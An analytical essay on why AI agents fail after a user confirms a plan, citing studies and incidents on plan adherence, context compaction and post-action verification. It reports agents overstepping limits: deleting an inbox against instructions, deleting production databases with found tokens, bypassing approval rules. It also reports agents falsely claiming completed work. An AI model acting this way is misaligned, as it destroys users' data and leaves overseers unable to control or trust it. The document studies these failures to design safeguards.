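The rows are only roughly comparable, since the tasks, models and scoring rules differ. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 100 percent on the complete tool-use tasks because the researchers kept only tasks on which it and two other models had succeeded at least once in three attempts.

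All the experiments in which questions were answered used simulated users, who are probably easier to work with than real ones. They reply at once and always know the missing information. In the coding experiment, the simulated user knew which files needed changing, which someone reporting a problem often wouldn't. DeepSeek-V2 asked for file locations on 31 percent of the problems and fixed 13 percent of those, but only 5 percent of the rest. According to Vijayvargiya and colleagues, it did worse when it could ask questions but didn't get the file locations than when it could not ask at all.

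*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) supports this concern. It compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, cooperated more, and objected less often when an interaction went wrong. These differences can change how often the agent succeeds.

The bias doesn't always favour the agent. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who worked with an agent on retail tasks. The simulations overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones. Changing the model that played the user shifted the agent's success rate by up to 9 points, more than the gain from clarification on the simulated office work.

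## Why a confirmed plan may not be the plan carried out

Suppose the restatement was right, and the user read it carefully and confirmed it. The agent can still do something else. Let e be the chance that an agent with the right interpretation spoils the result while carrying it out. A misreading gets past the user with probability p × (1 − s × n), as before, so the chance of a good result is:

(1 − p × (1 − s × n)) × (1 − e)

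With the earlier figures for p and s, a user who notices half of the visible errors lets 13 percent of tasks go ahead on a misreading. If e is 25 percent (another invented figure), the user gets a good result about 65 percent of the time. Noticing every visible error would raise this to about 71 percent, and a restatement that also exposed every misreading would raise it to 75 percent. Any further improvement requires reducing e, which agreeing on what the user wants does not do.

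Pilots also sometimes read back an instruction correctly and then do something else. A level bust is a deviation of more than 300 feet from an aircraft's cleared altitude. Learmount reported in Flight International in the mid-2000s that, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority, a correct readback followed by a wrong action had been twice as common since 2004 as any other cause of level busts, including misheard clearances. Prevention campaigns had barely changed the pattern.

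Controllers correct many wrong readbacks before the aircraft strays, so mistakes made after a correct readback will make up a large share of those that remain. The figures therefore don't mean that readbacks are useless, and they don't show how often a pilot who reads back correctly then flies to the wrong altitude. After the readback, the crew still has to get several things right, including the altimeter setting. A pilot who sets it to the wrong pressure can see the assigned altitude on the dial while flying at the wrong height.

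### The plan is only text

When a user approves a plan, the harness usually leaves it in the model's context, the text the model reads before writing each response. The context also holds the original instruction, the conversation and the results of earlier tool calls. An ordinary harness may check whether a tool call needs permission, but not whether it is part of the plan. The plan therefore affects what happens only by influencing the model, which everything else in the context also influences.

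Suppose the user has confirmed the following plan. The agent will find the accounts marked Closed with a closing date in 2025, leave out any with an unpaid invoice, copy the rest, compare the copies with the originals, and then delete the originals. The agent could still depart from it in several ways:

- The harness condenses a long context, and the summary no longer mentions unpaid invoices.
- The agent copies the accounts, sees no error message, and deletes the originals without comparing anything.
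- The comparison tool can't read attachments, so the agent only checks that the number of records is the same.
- A colleague reopens an account after the agent has made its list, and the plan doesn't cover that case.

(A command can also have effects that the agent did not expect, even when it follows the plan exactly.)

### How often agents keep to their own plans

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared three ways of running the same model:

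- With no plan, the model chooses one action, sees the result, and chooses the next. Researchers call this loop ReAct.
- With a plan in context, the model first writes a plan and then works through the same loop with the plan in front of it.
- With an enforced plan, the model chooses one of four kinds of plan, and ordinary software then runs the task through a control loop built for that kind.

The second arrangement is closest to the usual plan mode. To score its runs, a program removed plan text that didn't describe an action, then tried to match each remaining step to something the agent had done. A run counted as following the plan only if every scorable step had a match, in the planned order. The agent could take extra actions in between.

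The researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on four benchmarks. The table shows how often the three models kept their plans, from the lowest rate to the highest.

| Tasks | All plans | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) | 22–27 percent | 53–92 percent | 37–50 percent | 5–21 percent | 0–1 percent |
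| Tasks on many websites (Mind2Web) | 28–45 percent | 62–73 percent | 25–39 percent | 13–31 percent | 9–13 percent |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 12–25 percent | 33–48 percent | 13–26 percent | 4–16 percent | 6–21 percent |
| Tasks on copies of a few websites (WebArena) | 42–68 percent | 66–85 percent | 59–69 percent | 40–64 percent | 18–52 percent |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22 to 45 percent for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out the lowest result, Gemma's 12.1 percent on software repairs. The text also gives higher rates for WebArena than the table does.

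Plans of six or seven steps fared worse than the shortest plans for every model on every benchmark. Part of this decline follows from the scoring rule. If an agent had an 85 percent chance of keeping each step, independently of the others, it would keep all of a five-step plan 44 percent of the time and all of a ten-step plan 20 percent. On the household tasks, two of the three models declined faster than such compounding alone would explain, but the longer plans may have been for harder tasks.

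The rule is strict, because an agent that skips one of eight steps gets the same score as one that ignores the whole plan. It is also hard to apply, so the percentages are rough. When two people judged 100 of the household runs, they agreed on only 71. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the program's agreement with each of them was similar (0.31 and 0.34).

Some departures were probably sensible. In one household run, the agent had to heat a tomato and throw it away, and its plan gave two places where the tomato might be. It opened the fridge, then took the tomato from the countertop, which was reasonable. But it then tried to heat the tomato twice, opened the microwave three times, and never reached the garbage can. The scoring program checks the order of the steps, so its score doesn't distinguish between good and bad reasons for leaving the plan.

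Oota and colleagues did not test the largest current models, which may keep to their plans better. No user had approved the plans, either. A harness could tell the model that the user has approved the plan and that the model must not deviate from it, which might make the model follow the plan more often.

### What happens when software runs the plan

The four kinds of enforced plan differ in how much freedom they leave the agent. With a fixed plan, the agent must follow the steps it wrote at the start, without revising them. With a sequential plan, it can revise the remaining steps after each one. With a hierarchical plan, one part of the system splits the task into subgoals and assigns them to other parts. With a search plan, the system writes up to four plans, runs each from a fresh start, and has a judge model pick the best attempt.

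The table shows how often DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed the task under most of these arrangements. In the last column, the model itself chose the kind of plan.

| Tasks | No plan | Plan in context | Fixed plan, enforced | Hierarchical, enforced | Search, enforced | Model's choice, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 44 percent | 48 percent | 56 percent | 84 percent | 92 percent | 72 percent |
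| Software repairs | 38 percent | 36 percent | 37 percent | 44 percent | 40 percent | 42 percent |
| WebArena | 46 percent | 47 percent | 37 percent | 54 percent | 58 percent | 46 percent |
| Mind2Web | 5.8 percent | 3.8 percent | 4.8 percent | 4.1 percent | 5.7 percent | 5.1 percent |

Putting a plan in the context made little difference to DeepSeek's success, and on two benchmarks the model did slightly worse with a plan than without one. Enforcing the plan helped much more on the household tasks. The paper's headline gain, from 48 to 92 percent, comes from search, which averaged more than three attempts per household task. Extra attempts don't explain all of that gain. Search still beat the loop without a plan on the household tasks by 12 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model, when the loop had three attempts and the same judge. But an archiving agent can't repeat an account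 deletion and keep the best attempt, so the hierarchical result, 84 percent, is a better guide to what enforcement could do in a live system.

Enforcing a fixed plan comes closest to carrying out exactly what a user approved. Compared with leaving the plan in context, it raised DeepSeek's success by 8 points on the household tasks but lowered it by 10 points on WebArena. Software can make an agent take the steps in order, but it can't ensure that the agent is able to complete them. The three models completed every step of a fixed plan in only 54 to 73 percent of household tasks before they ran out of moves.

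The quality of the written plan also predicted success poorly. A judge model that saw only the goal and the plan, much as a user does at confirmation, gave DeepSeek's household plans an average of 2.84 out of 3 when the plan was in context, yet the agent completed fewer than half of those tasks. For the two models in this comparison, the correlation between a plan's score and success was at most 0.18 across all arrangements. Most plans scored close to the maximum, which makes a strong correlation less likely but also means the scores gave little warning of failure.

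### Steps the agent can't carry out

A person can write a good plan that the agent lacks the skill to execute. The office-kitchen robot in Ren and colleagues' test, for example, sometimes failed to carry out correct plans.

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, tested execution separately from planning by giving agents plans based on experts' annotations. The test used 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the user's home store. The plans were short, averaging three subgoals. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano completed every subgoal in only 38.5 percent of the plans and succeeded at 36.4 percent of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3 percent.

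Many of the errors were basic. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and about a third of the web addresses it tried to open directly did not work. When it got stuck, it often ran a Google search or guessed an address, and about one action in six took it outside the website it was supposed to use. It could then return an answer from a different site, so a user who had approved "Look up the opening hours on the shop's website" might unknowingly receive opening hours from somewhere else.

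These are small, cheap models from 2025, and larger ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes. GPT-5 nano also judged whether subgoals and tasks succeeded, though the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand.

How the agent expresses its actions affects which errors it makes. When GPT-5 nano had to write out each action in full, 34 percent of its actions were invalid, for example because they referred to a nonexistent button. When it chose from a numbered list of actions, only 2 percent were invalid, but it then tended to pick a valid action arbitrarily if it didn't know what to do. These mistakes are harder to detect because the website returns no error. Aghzal and colleagues recommend giving agents a way to report uncertainty or ask for clarification during execution, so that they don't have to act at every step.

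### A limit that dropped out of the context

A model can only read a certain amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, the harness may replace the older text with a summary, a process called compaction. The summary leaves out some details, possibly including a limit the user set at the start.

This appears to have happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as a director of alignment and safety research at Meta. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort her email. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she asked it to check an inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway. Yue sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it kept going until she ran to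 her computer and ended the process.

The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* reports Yue's explanation that the agent lost her instruction during compaction. PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* (2026) quotes a reply in which she says the same workflow had worked for weeks on a test inbox, which made her overconfident. Her real inbox was much larger. If compaction was the cause, the test could not have revealed the problem, because a small inbox would never have filled the context.

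The case matters for clarification loops because the missing instruction was the one telling the agent to wait for Yue's confirmation. The agent lost that rule, which existed only as text in the context, rather than changing a plan she had confirmed. If a harness relies on the model to remember to ask, the whole loop can be lost like any other instruction.

The evidence for the cause is limited. The story is based on Yue's posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer raises the possibility that it never happened. Confirming her explanation would require a record of what was in the agent's context when it started deleting, and the press reports don't include one.

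The agent's own account can't settle whether it ignored Yue's rule or lost it through compaction. When Yue asked what had happened, the agent acknowledged that it had broken her rule by acting without approval. Taken literally, this would suggest that it still had the rule when it acted. But a model writes such an answer from its current context, so once Yue had brought up the rule, the agent could apologise for breaking it whether or not the rule had been in its context an hour earlier.

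The failed attempts to stop it may have a simpler explanation. Other users pointed out that OpenClaw aborts its work when it receives the single word "stop". Yue's messages used other wording, so the harness probably passed them to the model as ordinary text, no more binding than her original order to wait.

Afterwards, the agent wrote the approval rule into a memory file that survives compaction. This should keep the rule in the model's context, but the model could still fail to follow it.

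### Going beyond what the user allowed

Agents also exceed their instructions on short tasks, where compaction is unlikely to be the reason. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 documented cases of this and develops them into 286 test tasks. Each task has an instruction, completion criteria, and a list of actions the user has not authorized. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but may not post from the user's account. In the run the paper describes, the agent posted a reply containing sensitive code and then reported the correct fix.

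The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs in total. The agent took at least one unauthorized action in 19.2 percent of runs. Across configurations, the rate ranged from 10.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 percent for GLM-5.3. Reasoning effort made almost no difference overall (19.3 percent at low effort and 19.1 percent at high effort), but GPT-5.6 Sol's rate varied from about 14 to 19 percent depending on the harness.

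Among the runs in which the agent completed the task, 19.1 percent included an unauthorized action, so completion did not show that the agent had stayed within its limits. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped about as often when the action would directly harm safety or privacy (17.9 percent of runs) as when it would not (20.8 percent), and the difference was not statistically significant. The coding agents in Ji and colleagues' test were similarly insensitive to whether a mistake would spread.

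The 19.2 percent rate does not apply to everyday use. The researchers built the tasks from known failures, added pressures that might cause an agent to misbehave, and left the forbidden actions technically possible. But they looked only for the unauthorized actions on each task's list, so they would have missed any others.

Agents overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6 percent of runs in which they did not. The difference remained after adjustment for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. This is only an association, because the agents chose when to ask. They may have asked mostly in tasks where the limit was easy to see, and they might have overstepped less in those tasks anyway. Even if asking helped, agents still overstepped in about one in seven of the runs in which they asked. The simulated user refused any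 unauthorized action that an agent proposed, but an agent could ask about one action and then take another without asking.

Similar failures occur outside the laboratory. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and an incident can belong to several. In the largest group, with 261 incidents, the system went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, but it bought a dozen for about $31. In 81 incidents, users could not easily pause, redirect or limit the system. In one, a company founder had told Replit's coding agent to freeze all changes, but it deleted the company's production database.

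These counts cover failures that reached the press, so they don't measure how common each kind is. The collection also covers much more than planning agents. In about two-thirds of the incidents, a person was involved in every action the system took, as in an ordinary chat.

Wang and colleagues argue that a prohibition typed into a prompt is one request among others, and that the agent can still violate it. They also list ways an approval step can fail. The agent can skip it, or the user can approve without looking. The step may be missing for the operation that matters, as when a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records without needing approval. An agent can also inherit the authority of the person meant to approve its actions. Amazon's Kiro agent took over an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug and bypassed the rule requiring two people to approve production changes.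 It then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

### When circumstances change

A confirmed plan describes what to do in the situation the user and agent expected. If the situation changes, the agent may have to choose between following the plan and serving the purpose behind it.

Shattuck's experiment with US Army officers shows how hard this is for people. Company commanders briefed their orders back to their battalion commander, who could correct any misunderstanding, and Shattuck then told them that something had changed. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the company commanders' 32 decisions. Three of the 17 matched only by coincidence, because the company commander had misread the situation. Three more differed substantially, but the battalion commander accepted them because the company commander was thinking along the right lines. Without these six,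 only 11 of the 32 decisions (34 percent) matched.

The experiment had no group that skipped the briefing, so it can't show whether the briefings helped. The officers who did well referred to the commander's statement of intent and planned to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Among those who did poorly, one decided to move his unit when there was too little time, so the enemy would have hit it from the side on the way. A few waited for more information before acting. Some stuck to their assigned mission even though a major event nearby had put the battalion's wider goal at risk. Oota and colleagues' scoring program would have given these last officers full marks for keeping to the plan.

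Agents that revise their plans face a similar trade-off. In part of Aghzal and colleagues' study, agents wrote their own plans and could revise them once if a subgoal failed. Revision substantially improved task success, but the new plans were less like the ones based on experts' annotations. When agents wrote their plans in a formal planning language, the share of expert steps missing from them rose from 2.2 to 14.5 percent. The agents may have already completed some of these steps or no longer needed them. But if the archiving agent revised its plan after a failed comparison, it might leave out the comparison and then delete the originals. The revision would look like an improvement if it were judged by whether the accounts had left the live system.

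The colleague who reopens an account creates the opposite problem. The confirmed plan is to delete the originals of every account on the list, so an agent that follows it exactly will remove a client the firm is dealing with again. If the user had confirmed only the steps, the agent would have no indication that this was wrong. A restatement that also gave the purpose, such as "so that the live system contains only clients we still deal with", would give the agent a reason to leave the account alone or to ask. The purpose would still be one more piece of text in the context, and the agent would have to notice that the account had been reopened.

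## Why a correctly issued command can still produce the wrong result

An agent can issue exactly the commands a confirmed plan requires and still produce the wrong result. A command is an instruction to other software, such as a file system or a database, and its effect depends on how that software works and what state it is in. The agent usually learns the outcome from a short message the software returns, which may reveal little about what changed.

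These failures count towards e, the chance that an agent with the right interpretation still produces the wrong result. Most come from facts that neither the user nor the agent is considering when the user confirms.

### Four ways the archiving job can go wrong

Suppose the user has confirmed that the agent should copy 212 closed accounts to the archive, compare the copies with the originals, and then delete the originals.

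A command can fail silently. The export tool might skip any account with a very large attachment, note this in a log file, and still return the code that normally means success, so that only 207 accounts reach the archive. If the agent checks only the archived copies against the originals, it finds 207 perfect matches, and the deletion then destroys the only record of the other five.

A command can also affect more data than the agent expected. Many databases delete dependent records along with the main one (a cascading delete). If a closed account shares a contact person with an open one, deleting the closed account may remove that person from the open account too. Translating the agent's query into plain English would not reveal this, because the rule is in the database's settings, not in the query.

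The world can change after the user confirms, or between two of the agent's steps. Suppose the agent copies an account to an archive at 10:00 and compares the copy with the original at 10:05. At 10:07 a bookkeeper adds a final payment to the original, and at 10:10 the agent deletes the original. The archived copy lacks that payment. The agent could prevent this by making the deletion conditional, so that the database removes an account only if nobody has changed it since the comparison.

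Finally, the agent can report success without checking the result. "I archived 212 accounts" may just repeat the number in the plan. An unchecked report does no damage itself, but it hides the other failures while they are still easy to repair. Five missing accounts are much easier to rebuild the same afternoon than two years later, when a tax inspector asks for them.

### The Gemini CLI incident

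In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder. According to a Slashdot summary of Mashable's report, he could not find the folder afterwards, and after several failed searches the agent told him it had lost his data. The agent had reportedly failed to create the folder but carried on as if it existed, and its move commands overwrote all but one of the files, according to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page.

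Some move commands behave differently depending on whether the destination folder exists. If it does, the command puts the file inside it. If it doesn't, the command may treat the folder's name as a new name for the file. When several files are moved one at a time, the first takes that name, the second replaces the first, and so on until only the last is left. Each move after the first can succeed as a command even though it destroys the previous file.

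Almost all the evidence comes from Gupta, who published a report, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, under the name anuraag2601, along with a session log that the AI Incident Database describes as "purported". The cause of the loss is less certain than the loss itself, because the agent was guessing afterwards when it wrote that the command to create the folder "likely failed silently" and that it had misread the moves as successful. It also wrote that the moves had sent the files to an unknown location, but if the files had overwritten one another, most of them no longer existed.

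The database entry mentions no restatement or approval. Even a perfect confirmation would not have helped, because the request was clear and the obvious plan (create the folder, then move the files) was what Gupta wanted. He could not have known from the plan that the first step would fail. If the agent had checked that the folder existed before the first move, it could have found the problem while every file was still intact.

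### The PocketOS incident

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and customer records. On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live production database, which its customers depended on, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account of what led up to it. Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. It found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted the volume in nine seconds with a single call to Railway's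 programming interface (API).

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the command, the token the agent found, and the loss of a production volume. The two accounts differ on other points.

| | Crane, about 30 hours after the deletion | Railway, a few days later |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | Stored in the same volume and deleted with it, so the newest usable copy was three months old | Railway also kept off-site copies, but the deletion made the backups look unavailable |
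| Access token | Every token had full access, with no way to limit it | Narrower tokens existed, but the setup process did not make the choice obvious |
| Data | Railway could not say whether recovery was possible | Railway recovered the database, and the customer had all its data back |

Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover data from the past few months, but Railway said the data was recovered, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the recovery.

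A volume deleted on Railway's website remained recoverable for 48 hours, but the command went through the API, which deleted volumes immediately. A Railway employee had explained this difference in a support thread titled *Postgress volume lost* to another customer, who lost a volume on April 13. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

The evidence for what the agent believed is much weaker. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only" and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. Like the apology from the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, this explanation is not a reliable record of why the agent acted.

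Nobody confirmed the deletion. Crane says he never asked for it, and Railway's API did not require a confirmation. Even a perfect confirmation of the original task would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent decided to delete something only after it ran into the credential problem.

A confirmation just before the deletion might have helped, depending on what it showed. If the agent had asked, "May I delete the staging volume to fix the credentials?", the question would have contained the same mistake, and Crane could reasonably have said yes. If the harness had looked up the volume in Railway's records and shown that the production database was using it, which the agent had not checked, he would almost certainly have refused.

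### False claims of completion

Crane learned of the deletion quickly, but users often have only the agent's final report to go by. *MCAIR* (2026) defines a false completion report using two yes-or-no judgements, whether the agent completed the task and whether it claimed to in its report. The report is false if the agent claimed completion but the task is incomplete. An agent that fails and admits it has reported faithfully.

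To measure this, researchers need evidence of the outcome other than the agent's own account. *From Language to Action* (2026) checks a model's assessment of its own success against the state of a simulated robot's world, and finds that models can assess a failed task as a success.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares customer-service agents' closing messages with the final state of the system they were working on. The data cover 9,876 simulated conversations by eight model families. In one typical failure, an airline agent tells the customer that it has changed the reservation and refunded $686, but the database contains no such change.

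| Tasks | Successful runs | Failed runs | Failed runs that claimed success | Estimated share of success claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,404 | 393 | 45 percent | 11 percent |
| Retail | 3,134 | 895 | 47 percent | 12 percent |
| Telecom | 3,608 | 442 | 3 percent | 0.4 percent |

The last column is calculated as if every successful run ended with a claim of success. In that case, about one in nine customers told that a booking change had gone through would be misinformed.

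The telecom result may suggest how to prevent this, because the simulated customer in those tasks could check the state independently. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since telecom was the only domain of this kind and could differ from the others in many ways. The rate also varied by model. GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success in 13 percent of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79 percent. In its reasoning, the Qwen model tended to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

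Advani also reports a rate of 75.8 percent for coding agents working with everyday apps. The figure comes from older models, such as GPT-4o, and covers only failed runs in which the agent explicitly recorded success or failure, so it isn't a good guide to current agents.

An agent can also claim to have finished work it only partly did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues tested 12 recent models for this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). The agents had to review sets of files, such as a software team's backlog or a billing service's code, and explain how they had scoped the review. All the files for a task fitted into each model's context window. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had received even one line unique to that file.

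In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9 percent), the agent left at least one file unread. It claimed to have read everything in 52.8 percent of these incomplete reviews, didn't disclose the unread files in another 27.5 percent, and admitted to them in 19.6 percent. If none of the complete reviews reported unread files, 63 percent of the reports that admitted none described an incomplete review.

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 percent of these defects, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted they had not read everything missed 76.8 percent, but their users at least knew that the review was incomplete.

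Using several agents did not solve the problem. In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to hand part of the work to helper agents. More reviews then covered every file, but when a review was incomplete, the report omitted this in 83 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. The main agent may be passing on what its helpers told it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can relay such claims without verifying them.

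These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary work, because the researchers made the tasks demanding when simpler sets of files did not reliably produce false claims. There were only five tasks, and a language model classified the reports, although software determined which files each agent had read.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, because the grader can't always tell whether the work was done, but they did not test this. OpenAI reports that training an earlier model, o3, on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure reduced its false claims. Even so, the three later GPT-5.6 models in this test claimed a full review in 48.4 percent of their incomplete runs.

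### Severe failures that are hard to notice

Users can correct a false report only if something makes them doubt it. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied what users complain about when they delegate work to agents. They collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model identified 4,367 posts that described a failure, and these contained 6,623 separate instances.

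The researchers sorted the failures into 23 categories in a taxonomy called MANDATE. One category, execution misrepresentation, covers agents that misreport what they did and accounts for 10.3 percent of the instances. In one post, a user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise.

That 10.3 percent is a share of complaints, not the rate at which agents make false reports. People tend to post about unusual or annoying failures, and they can't post about failures they never discover. Many of the posts also came from coding communities.

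Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people who often delegate tasks to agents. Participants read descriptions of five kinds of failure, said which they had experienced, and rated how serious and how easy to notice each was. The ranking of failures by participants' experience had almost no correlation with the ranking by Reddit reports (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match).

Participants rated the more severe failures as harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories. The failures they considered both severe and hard to notice included execution misrepresentation and taking a consequential action without asking, as the PocketOS agent did.

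These ratings are opinions about how easy failures are to notice, not a test of whether people notice them, and only 14 to 17 people rated each category. Familiarity may also explain part of the correlation, because people who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it. Common failures would therefore tend to look mild and visible even if they were neither. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on users to discover the worst failures. One participant no longer trusts the agent's summaries and reviews the actual changes before accepting them.

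### Checking the result

An agent can catch many of these failures by checking the system after it acts:

1. Before it starts, the agent records the state it expects after each step, using the numbers in the preview the user confirmed.
2. After each step, it reads the relevant state with a separate query instead of relying on the message the command returned.
3. It compares what it finds with what it expected, and stops if they differ.
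4. It writes its report from what it found.

The checks for the archiving job might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Check | Expected | Found | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| After copying, how many of the listed accounts are in the archive? | 212 | 207 | Stop and report the five missing accounts |
| Just before deletion, how many originals have changed since the comparison? | 0 | 1 | Leave that account alone and report it |
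| After deleting one original, how many contacts do the open accounts have? | 2,650 | 2,649 | Stop and report the missing contact |

The agent deletes a single account first because checking the result afterwards can't prevent damage. If the deletion has an unexpected effect, the user has one contact to restore instead of dozens. This precaution would not have helped PocketOS, where one command did all the damage. The agent there needed to look up what was using the volume before it deleted anything.

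Stopping also means not improvising a repair. The PocketOS agent found a credential mismatch and deleted the volume to try to fix it.

A count can match even when the contents are wrong, so the agent should also compare the records. The harness can run these comparisons as ordinary code, which removes the risk that the model skips them or explains away a bad result. Having a second language model read the transcript is a poor substitute. Advani tested five models as judges, and none reliably distinguished false claims of success from true ones, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence. When the best judge flagged the most suspicious 10 percent of runs, it caught 13 percent of the false successes. A simple classifier trained on the wording of the runs caught 72 percent, but half of its flags were false alarms. For high-stakes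 work, Advani recommends checking the agent's actions directly against the state of the system.

Checking a system's state can also give a misleading result. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway's website made the backups look unavailable, although Railway says they still existed. Some systems take time to update, so a query that runs too soon may return the old state. An agent that gets a surprising result should check again, by a different route if possible, before drawing conclusions.

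The user should also be able to see the evidence. Mittal and colleagues suggest that interfaces show screenshots or short replays of what happened, so users don't have to choose between trusting the agent's report and reading a long log. For the archiving job, a few facts with a link to the query results would be enough: "207 of 212 accounts are in the archive. The export tool skipped five because of large attachments. I have not deleted any originals."

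Checks that compare the result only with the plan can all pass even if the agent misread "last year" and the user didn't notice.

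## What can be guaranteed, and by what means

How much a clarification loop improves the final result depends on what else can go wrong. On a long job, execution errors can do more damage than misread instructions. Preventing those errors takes other techniques, each with its own guarantee and gaps.

### How the stages combine

Let p be the chance that the agent misreads the instruction, as before, and let d be the chance that the loop catches a misreading and corrects it. In the earlier terms, d is the share of misreadings the restatement shows, multiplied by the share of those the user notices. An agent with the right interpretation then has to carry out k steps, and each succeeds with probability r. The chance of a good result is:

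(1 − p × (1 − d)) × r^k

The table uses illustrative values of 20 percent for p, 70 percent for d and 98 percent for r.

| Steps in the job (k) | No loop | With the loop | If the loop caught every misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72 percent | 85 percent | 90 percent |
| 20 | 53 percent | 63 percent | 67 percent |
| 60 | 24 percent | 28 percent | 30 percent |

On the 20-step job, the loop adds about nine percentage points to the success rate, and a perfect loop would add only four more. Even with a perfect loop, a third of the jobs would fail, although each step is 98 percent reliable.

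The formula assumes that failures are independent, but one cause, such as an expired password, can make several steps fail. If failures cluster in the same few runs, more runs finish without any than r^k predicts. The formula also ignores users who "correct" an interpretation that was already right, as some of He and colleagues' participants did.

Recovering from errors would improve the result more than a better loop would. If the agent detects and repairs a share c of its failed steps, the reliability of a step rises from r to r + (1 − r) × c. Repairing half of the failures would raise the 20-step result from 63 to 77 percent, and repairing 80 percent would raise it to 87 percent. Checking the system's state after each step helps the agent find failures, but the agent can repair them only if the damage is reversible.

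### Tying approval to the exact action

An approval gives little protection if the action can change after the user gives it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) addresses this for payments with a rule called dynamic linking. The payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The code that authorises the payment is specific to both and becomes invalid if either changes, and the provider may accept it only once.

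Some agent software does the same for commands. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the harness stores the exact command, its arguments and its working folder when it asks for approval, and later runs that stored version. If the request has changed since then, the harness rejects it. When the command runs a script, the harness also tries to identify and record the script's file, and refuses to run it if the file has changed since the approval. If it can't identify exactly one such file, it doesn't offer an approved run.

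*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a similar design for business software. The design stores both the command's parameters and the records that names in the request referred to. An approval for "the Miller account" would then stay attached to one particular Miller account.

The guarantee is that the command that runs is the one the user approved, but it doesn't cover the command's effects. OpenClaw's developers call their file check "best-effort" because a script can load other files that the check doesn't cover. An unchanged script that archives "all closed accounts" will also archive different accounts if the list of closed accounts changes after approval. It would be safer for the user to approve a list of account numbers than a search for closed accounts.

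Requiring approval of the literal command interrupts users more often, because even a harmless change to the command requires a new approval, and frequent prompts encourage users to approve without reading. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists several products, including ChatGPT Actions, whose approvals refer to the tool in general and not to the literal command.

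Approvals also need to expire when circumstances change. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a bank transfer that the user had approved on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another authorised payment then used part of the money. The agent framework, Agno, still made the transfer in all four such cases with each of three models. To prevent this, the software would have to store the condition with the approval and check it again just before acting.

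The same researchers followed approvals and rejections through to their effects and found that decisions can get lost at several points.

| Where the decision can get lost | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 300 approvals and 300 rejections in simulated retail tasks | Models left 7 approved requests unfinished and carried out no rejected action |
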